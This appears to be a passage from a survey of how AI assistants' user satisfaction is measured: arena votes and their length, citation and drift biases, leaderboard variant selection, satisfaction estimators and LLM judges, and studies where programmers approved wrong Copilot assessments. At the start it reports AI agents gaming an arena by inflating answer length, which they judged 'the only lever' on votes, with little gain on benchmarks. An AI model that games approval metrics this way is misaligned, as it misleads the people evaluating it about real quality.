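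After the first round, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its instructions and training answers to produce longer replies. Another used a reward model to choose training material. By the agent's own measurement, the reward model predicted votes about as well as answer length did.

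DeepSeek's assistant came last in the first round, when its typical answer was 61 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). In the second round, its typical answer was 508 tokens long, and its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA Instruct to 35 below. But on 12 benchmarks, it closed only another 4 per cent of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct. Across the ten assistants, gains in votes had no clear relation to gains on benchmarks (rank correlation −0.19).

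Longer answers may still have helped the people who asked. A fifth of the DeepSeek assistant's first-round answers had fewer than 150 characters, which is too short for many questions. Length also can't explain all the gains. The assistant trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before, and the one trained by Astra kept its place after its typical answer shrank from 519 tokens to 305. The second round used different questions and gave the agents more training time, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of any gain came from the votes.

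Citations raise a similar problem in arenas for assistants that search the web. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which collected about 12,000 votes, found that people tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims. A citation is useful to someone who checks it, but it can also make an answer look reliable to a voter who has not.

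### Rising standards

Votes can also change while the models stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026) studied 1,260,967 votes that visitors to Chatbot Arena cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only pairs in which both models were fixed versions, such as a dated release that its maker had promised not to change.

They describe each vote with a simple threshold model. The voter sees two answers of perceived quality q_A and q_B, and has a minimum standard r:

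$$\text{both are bad if } \max(q_A, q_B) < r; \quad \text{otherwise the answer with the higher } q \text{ can win}$$

If voters' standards rose, they would vote "both are bad" more often, but they wouldn't start to prefer the weaker model. For example, a voter who scores two answers 6 and 4 out of 10 would pick the first if the lowest score they accept is 5. If they raised that minimum to 7, they would reject both answers, even though they still think the first is better.

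The data largely fit this prediction. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1 per cent. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-to-late 2023 and in 2024. The share rose in every one of them, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. In 2024, when visitors cast 92 per cent of the votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner did not change. (That share had fallen during the first months of the data, when there were few votes and few models.)

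Ratings can change even when the ranking stays the same. If a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model, a larger share of these votes pushes every result closer to a draw. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If 64 per cent of all votes pick a winner, its lead in a simple two-model rating is about 75 points. If only 50 per cent do, the lead shrinks to about 58 points, although nobody has changed their mind about which model is better.

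Harsher votes could mean that the models got worse in some hidden way or that people started asking harder questions. Chen and colleagues found a similar rise after adjusting for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts (1.63 points a month), and also in easy English conversations with a single message (1.30 points). The rise also appeared both in models that anyone can download and in those that companies run themselves, and in the periods between changes to the website. But the researchers had no access to the text of the prompts, so they could not test whether people judged identical answers more harshly.

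The mix of voters may also have changed, with early enthusiasts giving way to sceptics, so Chen and colleagues tracked individual voters over time. Among 24,508 voters whose activity lasted at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the increase was 2.30 points a month, though this estimate rests on only 11,642 votes. The share of newcomers whose first vote rejected both answers also rose, by 1.25 points a month. The log identifies voters by internet address, so some "voters" may be several people sharing a connection.

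Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with two psychological theories. In expectation-confirmation theory, satisfaction depends on how a product performs compared with what the person expected. In adaptation-level theory, people judge each new thing against a standard formed by their experience of similar things. Someone who has used several better assistants since last year may therefore be disappointed by an answer that would once have pleased them. Voters were no harsher after a battle with a strong model, so a single strong answer doesn't seem to be enough to raise a person's standard, which may rise slowly.

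The data don't show which other assistants voters had used, so this explanation remains untested. Voters may also have learned to read more closely. In the example above, a voter with a standard of 5 might notice an extra flaw in each answer, score them 4 and 2 instead of 6 and 4, and reject both without having raised the standard.

Whatever causes the drift, organisers can correct for much of it by keeping some unchanged models in the arena as references. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15 per cent of one model's battles in January and 22 per cent in May. If the share rose by 6 points over the same months in battles between unchanged reference models, drift would explain all but 1 point of the 7-point rise.

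Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 unchanged models. Seventeen seemed to get significantly worse, and rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. For each model, they then subtracted the monthly trend in pairs that did not include it, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points.

The correction helps show whether a product has got worse, but the uncorrected figure may better measure current satisfaction. By August 2024, the average model on Chatbot Arena would score about 78 per cent against the average model of May 2023. Yet visitors rejected both answers 20.6 per cent of the time, about as often as at the start (19.4 per cent). Thumbs ratings inside products are also absolute judgements, so they may drift in the same way.

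### Choosing the best of several private versions

Developers can also raise a model's rating by choosing which version to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

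Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten versions that each have a true rating of 1,200, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest measured rating will be about 1.54 standard errors above the true value on average. The company can then publish a rating of about 1,215 without having improved anything. With 27 equal versions, the expected gain is about 20 points.

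A standard error of about 10 points is realistic for an arena score. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to the arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of roughly 10. With errors of that size, identical copies would differ by about 11 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual.

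The versions that companies test usually do differ, so some of the gain is real. If the true ratings of the ten versions also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest measured rating will be about 22 points above the average version's. About 11 of those points are luck, and 11 are a real advantage with Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues report larger gains in their simulations, but their figures are inconsistent: about 100 points from ten versions in a summary, and about 50 points from twenty in the main text.

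In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operator, LMArena, disputed several of the paper's claims. It argued that the effect of luck fades quickly as new votes come in. If a published rating combined equal numbers of votes from before and after the release, the 15 points in the first example would shrink to about 8, and a rating based only on new votes would have no such advantage on average. LMArena promised to state that all developers may test several versions. It also said that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

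The operator also said in a public statement, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." The software developer Simon Willison objected that a company can look at all the scores before deciding which model to release. New votes can correct for luck, but they can't show whether the winning version is more useful in general or merely better suited to people who vote in arenas.

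Companies with access to arena data can also use it to tailor their models to those voters. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third. They also trained versions of one model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of arena-style prompts scored by an LLM judge, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but brought little improvement on other tasks.

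In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled people who had tried the model and found it worse than some lower-ranked ones. A press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, gives a likely explanation. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it released. If so, even an accurate arena rating would have described a model that the public could not use.

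### Who votes

A ranking also depends on who votes. Suppose 80 per cent of an arena's visitors are programmers, who prefer model X to model Y 60 per cent of the time, and the rest are teachers, who prefer Y 70 per cent of the time. X wins 54 per cent of all votes and ranks first, although most teachers would be happier with Y. If teachers made up more than a third of the visitors, Y would rank first, even if the models and everyone's opinions of them stayed the same.

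Arenas provide little information about their voters. Compar:IA's public data contain no information about who voted, or even which votes came from the same person. On Chatbot Arena, Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1 per cent of voters cast 22 per cent of the votes on unchanged models.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues designed the PRISM dataset, published in 2024, to fill this gap. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, asked about their backgrounds and what they wanted from an assistant, and had them rate answers in about 8,000 conversations with 21 models. Participants chose different topics and preferred different models, and the ranking of the models changed with who was in the sample. Differences between groups can reflect what people chose to discuss as well as what they value in an answer, because participants wrote their own prompts.

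Organisers can also choose their voters, as in *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where trained and paid annotators judged how well models handle social situations. At least three annotators assessed each pair of answers and had to explain their choices in writing, which shows why an answer won, as an ordinary arena vote does not. But a language model had written the situations, so the annotators could not say whether an answer met a need of their own.

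### Votes and correct answers

Despite these problems, votes do contain information about ability. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, assistants that did better on benchmarks also tended to get higher ratings. The rank correlation was 0.73, which is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for ten assistants, but an individual assistant could still rank very differently on the two measures. The assistant trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 solved 67 per cent of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 22 per cent for NVIDIA Instruct, but came eighth of ten in the votes. It often reasoned at length, hidden from voters, before giving a short answer or running out of space.

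Benchmarks measure abilities that many visitors don't need, so voters aren't always mistaken when their votes disagree with benchmark results. A preference for wrong answers is more worrying. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to judge answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Voters can easily see that an answer is short or badly written, but they have to know the facts or look them up to notice a factual error.

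Each voter in an arena can also ask a different question, and most of these questions come with no reference answer to check the responses against. A high rating is good evidence that voters preferred a model's answers to its rivals' when they read them, but researchers have to check the answers to find out how many were true.

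## Estimating satisfaction without asking the user

Unlike Arena visitors, most people who use an assistant in a product neither vote nor rate, so a company has to estimate their satisfaction from the conversation. Some estimates are based on signs of approval or annoyance in the user's messages, others on the quality of the assistant's answer, and some also use the person's past ratings. The obvious test is to compare these estimates with users' own ratings, but many studies have used ratings from outside annotators instead.

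### From thumbs to a rubric

PARADISE used a survey to find out how much weight callers gave to task success and to delays. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to chatbots. Microsoft researchers developed its three-step method, SPUR, which uses a few hundred rated conversations to write a checklist, then scores unrated conversations against it.

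First, GPT-4 reads conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down. If the user clicked "like", GPT-4 is prompted to identify how the user expressed satisfaction. It can give up to three reasons based on the text, or answer that there are none. A matching prompt covers dissatisfaction in the conversations that users disliked.

Second, GPT-4 condenses these reasons into two ten-item rubrics, one for satisfaction and one for dissatisfaction. The reasons don't all fit into one prompt, so GPT-4 processes them in batches of 100. It writes a rubric from the first batch, then writes a new one from that rubric and the second batch, and so on until the last batch.

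Third, GPT-4 applies the rubrics to a new conversation. It answers yes or no to each item. For every yes, it gives a score from 1 to 10 for how likely the behaviour is to affect the user's overall satisfaction, and every no scores 0. The final score is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i - \sum_{j=1}^{10} d_j$$

where each s is the score on a satisfaction item and each d is the score on a dissatisfaction item. R can therefore range from −100 to 100.

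The bakery owner who got the wrong growth rate would score high on this measure. GPT-4 might give 8 points because the owner thanked the assistant, 7 for accepting its answer, 5 for asking for help with another task and 5 for showing no frustration, a total of 25. The prompt instructs GPT-4 to use the assistant's answers only as context for the user's words, so the mistake would not lower the score even if GPT-4 detected it. The score may be right as an estimate of satisfaction, because the owner was satisfied, but it doesn't measure errors that the owner missed.

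Some items in the rubric for Microsoft's Copilot are doubtful even as signs of satisfaction. One counts a long and varied conversation as a good sign, although Nam and colleagues found that annoyed developers had longer conversations than happy ones. Another counts politely correcting the assistant's mistakes as a sign of satisfaction. The item for lack of frustration also gives points when users are annoyed but don't express it.

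Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on 50,000 Copilot conversations with thumbs ratings. They used about 400 to learn the rubrics and 80 per cent of the collection for testing. Their main measure, F1, combines precision and recall. For dissatisfaction, precision is the share of flagged conversations in which the user really was dissatisfied, and recall is the share of dissatisfied conversations that the estimator flags. Then

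$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The researchers calculated F1 separately for satisfied and dissatisfied conversations and averaged the two, weighting each by its share of the data. SPUR scored 75.4 per cent and GPT-4 without the rubrics scored 68.3. But a linear regression on a numerical representation of the text scored 73.3 and cost much less. The rubrics' main advantage may be that they show developers which behaviour lowered a score, which the regression can't do.

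A publicly available reward model of the kind used in RLHF scored only 52.7. Lin and colleagues suggest that such models do badly because they learn from people who were not part of the conversation. They tested only one small model of this kind, so the result may not hold for the much larger reward models companies use today. But it is a reason to doubt that a model's score in training also measures how satisfied its users will be.

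A rubric also works less well outside the product it came from. The researchers tried the Copilot rubrics on three collections of dialogues about bookings, services and film recommendations. Learning new rubrics for each collection raised F1 by 13 per cent on average. The travel-booking rubric, for example, included users having to settle for an option they liked less, which hardly matters to someone asking Copilot a factual question.

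A more serious gap is that the test included only conversations with thumbs ratings. Lin and colleagues ran two classifiers on a week of live conversations, one trained to copy GPT-4's decisions about gratitude and the other its decisions about negative feedback. They found that users gave more positive feedback through thumbs and more negative feedback in words. A company could therefore get a higher approval rate from thumbs than from text in the same week, and the test on rated conversations can't show which is closer to the views of the silent majority.

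### Finding dissatisfaction in the next message

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested whether a detector can use a user's next message to identify dissatisfaction with the previous answer. They used 107 English conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 147 (17.8 per cent) came straight after such an answer.

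Only 18 per cent of the messages were dissatisfied, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right 82 per cent of the time. Because this makes accuracy misleading, the researchers used the area under the precision–recall curve instead. They sorted the messages from highest to lowest by the detector's dissatisfaction score, then moved a cut-off down the list and calculated precision and recall at each point. The area under the resulting curve is the average precision across all levels of recall.

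Suppose that two of ten messages follow a disappointing answer, and that a detector ranks them first and fifth. Precision is 1/1 when the cut-off is at first place and 2/5 when it is at fifth, so the area is the average of the two, or 70 per cent. A perfect detector would score 100 per cent, while one that ranked messages at random would score about 17.8 per cent on Saito and colleagues' data, the same as the share of dissatisfied messages.

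The table shows the results for three detectors. BERT-small is a small language model that the researchers trained on part of the data. GPT-5.1 received only instructions. The outlier detector uses numerical representations of the text to identify messages that differ from most others.

| What the detector reads | BERT-small | GPT-5.1 | Outlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's answer | 32.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
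| The user's next message | 33.1% | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| The answer and the next message | 33.0% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| The user's previous and next messages | 33.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% |

The best results are well above chance but still poor. In 1,000 messages, 178 would follow a disappointing answer. A detector that finds half of these with a precision of one third would catch 89, miss the other 89, and wrongly flag 178 messages from people who had no complaint.

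BERT-small estimated satisfaction almost as well from the assistant's answer alone as from the user's reaction to it. Some kinds of answer may disappoint people more often, in which case the user's next message adds little. BERT-small's score may also be inflated, because the researchers split the data by message, so messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and the test data. GPT-5.1 had no such training data, so the gap between the two models may be weak evidence of which is better at inferring satisfaction.

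When GPT-5.1 also saw the assistant's answer, its score fell almost to chance. In one example from Saito and colleagues, the assistant explained how to write a search function and the user replied with a line of code for displaying the results. GPT-5.1 wrongly classified this as dissatisfaction, perhaps because the user seemed to change the subject. SPUR's rubric for Copilot also treats an abrupt change of topic as a bad sign, but people often move on because they have what they need.

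The user's previous message helped the outlier detector more. One person asked for Instagram profile text for a shop that sells Apple watches, disliked the result and wrote only "SHORTER". The word alone gives a detector little information, but it stands out next to the earlier request. Dissatisfied messages that were easier to detect with the previous message averaged 10.4 words, compared with 27.6 for those that were easy to detect in every setting.

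Other cases suggest that better software would not solve the whole problem. One user who wanted more unusual uses for a brick wrote "10 more" and then "5 more", but marked the answer in between as dissatisfying. Most readers would take "5 more" as a sign of interest, and SPUR's rubric counts requests for more information as a sign of satisfaction. In a Japanese conversation, a user told the assistant it was wrong and that they had meant a programme now on television, but did not mark the answer as dissatisfying. The advantage of including the previous message also disappeared in Polish, Spanish and Japanese, although these collections had only 29 to 192 messages each.

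### Estimators that nearly always predict satisfaction

An estimator that judges the answer itself doesn't need the user's reply, which may never come. But the datasets that researchers use to train such estimators contain few failures, so an estimator can score well without learning to recognise one. *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (Abolghasemi, 2026) describes a test of this called CAUSE. It uses dialogues about tasks such as booking hotels, and annotators had labelled 811 of the 851 test examples as satisfactory. GPT-4 rewrote the last answer in each example to reverse the label. For instance, if the assistant had confirmed that a guesthouse accepted children, the new answer might say that the assistant didn't know. Human annotators checked the results, and the researchers kept the 543 examples in which the label had changed. Most of the original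 dialogues were satisfactory, so 524 of the 543 rewritten ones were unsatisfactory.

The table compares four satisfaction estimators. BERT and ASAP were trained on thousands of labelled examples. ASAP also models how satisfaction changes from turn to turn. Zephyr and Mistral are general language models that were given only instructions and a few examples. The counts in the last two columns follow from the published accuracy and recall figures.

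| Estimator | Accuracy, original dialogues | Accuracy, rewritten dialogues | Original failures found (of 40) | Rewritten failures found (of 524) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.3% | 3.5% | 0 | 0 |
| ASAP | 95.0% | 4.2% | 19 | 14 |
| Zephyr | 73.8% | 89.0% | 15 | 465 |
| Mistral | 80.1% | 82.3% | 12 | 429 |

BERT labelled every dialogue as satisfied, so its accuracy on the original data was 95.3 per cent, the same as the share of "satisfied" labels. Even after the researchers repeated the dissatisfied training examples ten or twenty times to balance the data, its accuracy on the rewritten dialogues was below 13 per cent.

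ASAP detected almost half of the original failures but fewer than 3 per cent of the rewritten ones. The rewriting changed only the last answer, so ASAP seems to have relied mostly on the earlier conversation. That can work when bad answers tend to follow other bad answers, but it will miss a sudden mistake after several good turns.

Abolghasemi concludes that the general language models are more robust, which is clearly true on the rewritten dialogues. But Zephyr detected 89 per cent of the failures GPT-4 had written and only 38 per cent of the original ones, which suggests that GPT-4's failures were more obvious. On the original dialogues, Zephyr detected fewer failures than ASAP and raised 198 false alarms to ASAP's 22. A company that chose Zephyr because of its results on the rewritten dialogues might find that it misses many ordinary failures.

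Annotators, not users, assigned these labels by judging whether the system had understood the request and at least partly met it. Even an estimator that matched the labels perfectly would therefore show only how the conversation looked to an outsider.

### Predicting the answer's score or the person's habits

Wang and colleagues had scores from users themselves. Their evaluator uses notes about how a user rated earlier answers. It did only slightly better than a baseline that reused the user's score for a similar earlier turn without judging the new answer (correlations of 0.36 and 0.33).

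A simple model shows how much of the baseline's success could come from rating habits, such as usually giving 5s. Suppose that each score is the person's usual level plus a part that depends on the answer, and that the two are independent. The share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between people is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{person}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{person}} + \sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}$$

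If ρ is the share of variance in scores that comes from differences between people, two scores that one person gives to unrelated answers have a correlation of ρ, and the average of a long history has a correlation of √ρ with the next score. If habit alone explained the baseline's correlation of 0.33, ρ would be about 33 per cent for a prediction from one past score, or about 11 per cent (0.33²) for a prediction from the average of many. The true share may be lower, because the baseline searches for similar turns, and some of the correlation may come from a user disliking the same fault in both, such as in a travel plan and a recipe.

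The evaluator also directly uses rating habits. For each user and type of task, Wang and colleagues rank the predicted scores, then replace them with scores in the same proportions as the user's past ones. If a user gave 60 per cent 5s, 30 per cent 4s and 10 per cent 3s on other tasks, the top 60 per cent or so of the new answers get a 5. This corrects a judge that scores too high or too low, but it also means the evaluator can't detect when a user was much less happy than usual with a whole set of answers.

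The notes seem to contain more than users' rating habits. Wang and colleagues compared several versions of the evaluator on 1,594 turns from 20 users. Without notes, its F1 for finding dissatisfied turns (those with a score of 3 or less) was 0.05. Adding the notes raised it to 0.35, and the adjustment raised it further to 0.41. On the full data, the evaluator's F1 was 0.37, compared with 0.24 for a baseline that reused past scores. A fairer test of the correlation would subtract each user's average from the predicted and real scores, so that predicting which users tend to give high scores would not improve the result.

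Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, address the related problem that an estimator trained on everyone may learn mainly the preferences of the largest group. They studied 1,300 emotional support conversations in which the people seeking help rated the messages they received from one to five stars. They classed users as the "majority" if more than 60 per cent of their ratings were above three stars, and as the "minority" otherwise. The minority accounted for 18.6 per cent of conversations. These users often gave low ratings, but they need not share an age, culture or background.

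The two groups did differ in what they liked. The majority gave high ratings to 94 per cent of messages that offered emotional support, such as reassurance, and to 91 per cent of those that offered information, questions or advice. The minority gave high ratings to 44 and 33 per cent, respectively. An average over all users would have hidden most of this difference.

Fu and colleagues find the groups automatically by training two copies of an estimator. They assign each user to the copy that better predicts the text of that user's conversations, train each copy on the users assigned to it, and repeat. In the best round on validation data, this raised F1 for low ratings from 0.29 to 0.80 in the minority but lowered it from 0.21 to 0.08 in the majority. Each copy apparently became better at predicting its group's usual rating and, at least for the majority, worse at predicting exceptions.

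The complete method then trains a single estimator, rewarding correct predictions and penalising it for moving too far from the copy assigned to each user. Its gains were much smaller. For three versions of the same base model, F1 for low ratings rose from 0.24 to 0.29, from 0.27 to 0.36, and from 0.30 to 0.33. GPT-4.1-mini, with no training on the data, reached 0.40 but was worse at recognising high ratings. There is therefore only weak evidence that modelling a dissatisfied minority separately helps to find dissatisfaction.

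### Where LLM judges and users disagree

Generic LLM judges are cheap enough to score every conversation, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that they detect dissatisfaction no better than an evaluator that flags every turn as dissatisfied. In the whole collection, users gave 15.6 per cent of turns a score of 3 or less. If the test data had the same share, flagging every turn would give a precision of 0.156 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.27. The four generic judges that gave scores from 1 to 5 had F1 scores between 0.17 and 0.27. A SPUR-style rubric did slightly better, at 0.30.

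All of these judges used Qwen3-8B, a small model, so stronger models might do better. Replacing it with GPT-5.4-mini raised the correlation for the evaluator that reads notes about the user from 0.34 to 0.42 on the 20-user sample. Wang and colleagues did not report the same comparison for generic judges, so it isn't clear how much a stronger model can make up for having no information about the user.

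An evaluator can also give a low score for the wrong reason. Users in the study chose a reason from a short list after each low score they gave. The evaluator tended to cite "insufficient detail", even when the user had said that the answer failed to meet the request. In one case, a user wanted help with an anniversary gift, and the evaluator criticised the answer for ignoring their preferences about travel and language learning. The user gave a 2 and the evaluator a 3, so comparing only the scores would have suggested near agreement, but a developer who followed the evaluator's explanation would have fixed the wrong problem.

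Telling a model the user's score doesn't guarantee a sound explanation. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the real ratings from their training data and asked it to explain them step by step. It named the supporter's strategy correctly 63 per cent of the time. In about a quarter of cases, its assessment of how well the strategy suited the user didn't fit the rating. For example, it might say that the response matched the user's needs when the user had given it two stars.

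### When an estimate replaces the user

Some studies report "user satisfaction" without asking users. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study how satisfied people are when they write code with a chatbot, using 378 logged conversations from two public collections rather than a survey of the people who took part. They report lower satisfaction when people want to improve existing code and higher satisfaction when they ask for structured knowledge or algorithms. They also report that satisfaction falls as conversations get longer and turn towards correcting errors.

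The last finding shows how an estimate can become circular. If a scoring method treats a request to fix an error as a sign of dissatisfaction, it will link error correction to low satisfaction by definition, even if many of those programmers expected a few rounds of fixes and were pleased with the final code. Only ratings from the programmers could show whether they were dissatisfied.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark for comparing new models has a similar weakness. It takes 300 turns from real conversations, has each candidate model write a new answer, and uses the evaluator to predict how the original user would have rated it. The predicted averages for seven models ranged from 4.43 out of 5 for MiniMax M2.7 to 4.81 for Kimi K2.6. Users' own scores in the original conversations averaged 4.23. The new models may well be better, but the users never saw their answers. The margins of error account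 for differences between users but not for the possibility that the evaluator favours a certain style. Wang and colleagues recommend the benchmark as a first screening before a study with real users.

The benchmark replaces one answer at a time and leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged, so it can't show what the user would have said next. Some evaluators therefore use a language model to simulate the user and continue the conversation. The simulation is informative only if it reacts as real people do. Saito and colleagues' examples show that this could be hard to achieve, since a real person may respond to a disappointing answer with as little as "5 more".

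It might seem that errors in individual estimates would matter less when a company only wants to follow the average over millions of conversations. That depends on whether the errors stay the same. Let p be the true share of dissatisfied messages, t the share of these that a detector flags, and u the share of other messages that it flags by mistake. The share of all messages that it flags is then

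$$f = t\,p + u\,(1 - p)$$

For the imaginary detector above, p is 17.8 per cent, t is 50 per cent and u is about 21.7 per cent (178 false alarms among 822 messages), so it flags 26.7 per cent of all messages. If true dissatisfaction rose by about 7 points to 25 per cent, the detector would flag 28.7 per cent, a rise of 2 points.

A change in how people react can be more misleading. Suppose a new version of the assistant is friendlier but no more useful, and users are just as dissatisfied as before but less willing to say so. If the detector now catches 30 per cent of dissatisfied messages instead of 50, the share of all messages it flags falls from 26.7 to 23.1 per cent, and an A/B test would wrongly show an improvement.

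A company can correct for this by asking a random sample of users of each version whether the last answer met their needs. If enough of them reply, and those who reply are typical of the rest, their answers provide new values of t and u, and

$$p = \frac{f - u}{t - u}$$

recovers the true share. With the new version's t of 30 per cent, the formula gives 17.8 per cent again, and the apparent improvement disappears. The company would have to repeat the survey whenever the assistant's behaviour changed enough to affect how people respond to it.

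## Experiments that check users' ratings against measured results

A survey can correct an estimate of users' satisfaction, but it can't show whether satisfied users got what they needed. To find that out, researchers have to compare users' judgements with a separate measure of the same work, such as experts' answers or the time the work took. Two detailed comparisons come from software development.

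### Programmers who approved wrong assessments

Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, hired 49 programmers to work with GitHub Copilot CLI, an AI assistant that runs in a text terminal. The programmers had to judge whether iTrust, a medical-records system used as a research testbed, met requirements taken from HIPAA, the US law on the privacy and security of health information. These are non-functional requirements (NFRs), which concern properties of the whole system, such as keeping records intact, and no single test can settle whether a program has such a property.

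For each requirement, Copilot gave a verdict on a four-step scale from "satisfied" to "denied", explained its reasoning, and named the files and lines of code that supported it. The programmers rated their agreement with each part from 1 to 4, where 3 meant "agree". Two experts had reviewed the requirements independently, then discussed their differences until they reached a shared answer. After the researchers removed 15 low-quality responses, 34 dialogues remained.

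| Part of the assessment | Programmers' average rating, out of 4 | Score against the experts' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 3.27 | 0.381 (F1) |
| Reasoning | 3.31 | 0.520 (text similarity) |
| Code location | 3.34 | 0.203 (F1) |

The programmers agreed with 91 to 94 per cent of the assessments. One requirement was that the system "shall implement procedures for creating passwords", and Copilot cited ResetPasswordAction.java. Resetting a password is a different function from creating one, so the file was the wrong evidence, but the programmer strongly agreed with the assessment. The mistake is easy to miss because the citation is specific and clearly related to passwords.

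The F1 of 0.381 isn't directly comparable with the rate of agreement, because F1 isn't the percentage of verdicts that were right. But people who agreed with 91 per cent of Copilot's verdicts can't have caught many errors. Even if 70 per cent of the verdicts had been right, at least 21 per cent of all verdicts (91 minus 70) would have been both wrong and approved.

The score for reasoning is weaker evidence because it comes from BERTScore, which doesn't measure whether an explanation is correct. It compares numerical representations of the words in two texts. Two explanations can use similar words but reach opposite conclusions, and two correct explanations can use different words. Other similarity measures, which also don't measure correctness, gave the same explanations scores from 0.037, for shared pairs of words, to 0.774, for the similarity of the texts as a whole.

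The F1 score for code location, 0.203, is higher than both the precision (0.151) and the recall (0.142), which is impossible if all three describe the same set of results. Averaging over many requirements can't explain this, because each requirement's F1 is at most the average of its precision and recall, so the mean F1 can't exceed about 0.147. Perhaps the researchers left out of the F1 average any requirements for which Copilot found none of the right code, because the formula then divides zero by zero. The published figure could also be a mistake. In either case, Copilot rarely pointed to the same code as the experts, although some of its other choices may have been defensible.

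*On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code (2026)* describes a similar result with planted errors. Researchers asked a language model to write requirements that a program met and, as a control, requirements that it did not meet. Human evaluators, who saw the code excerpts linked to each requirement, almost always accepted the first kind and often accepted the second too. Some of the control requirements may have been accepted correctly, because the model could have accidentally written ones that the program did meet.

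### A satisfaction formula without accuracy

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues also used the PARADISE method to find out which features of a dialogue predicted the programmers' overall satisfaction. They started with 21 possible predictors in 32 dialogues and removed the least significant one at a time until only significant ones remained:

$$\mathcal{N}(\text{satisfaction}) = -0.583\,\mathcal{N}(\text{words}) - 0.485\,\mathcal{N}(\text{data}) + 0.422\,\mathcal{N}(\text{proactive})$$

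Here "words" is the average length of a response, "data" is the number of turns that supplied information, and "proactive" is the number in which the assistant took the initiative. As before, N measures each quantity in standard deviations from its average. Responses one standard deviation (about 105 words) longer than average therefore go with a satisfaction score about 2.1 points lower, on a questionnaire where scores ranged from 20 to 37. Visitors to arenas tended to prefer the longer answer, so the appeal of length depends on the task and the setting.

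The other two weights are hard to interpret. The number of turns that supplied information correlated almost perfectly with the total number of turns (0.981), so the formula can't separate a dislike of too much information from a dislike of long conversations. Long conversations may also be a sign that something went wrong, as they were among Google's annoyed developers. One dialogue contained 12 of the 36 proactive turns, so the weight on initiative may depend heavily on that dialogue.

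Task success was the last predictor the researchers removed (p = 0.134). They conclude that satisfaction did not depend on whether the system was right, but 32 dialogues are too few to establish that. With so few, a single predictor would need a correlation of about 0.35 with satisfaction to reach significance. Testing 21 predictors on this sample also makes it likely that some remained in the model by chance.

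It is also unclear what the study's "task success" scores measured. PARADISE measures task success with κ, which can't exceed 1, but the scores in this study ranged from 0.55 to 1.80. Their average of 0.95 is also hard to reconcile with the low scores against the experts' answers. The direct comparison of ratings with expert answers is therefore better evidence than the formula of a gap between approval and accuracy.

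The researchers warn developers not to train an assistant to score well on this formula. They expect this would make its wrong answers more convincing without making the assistant more accurate.

### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers chose 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

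Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. The table shows what the results imply for the same task with AI:

| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

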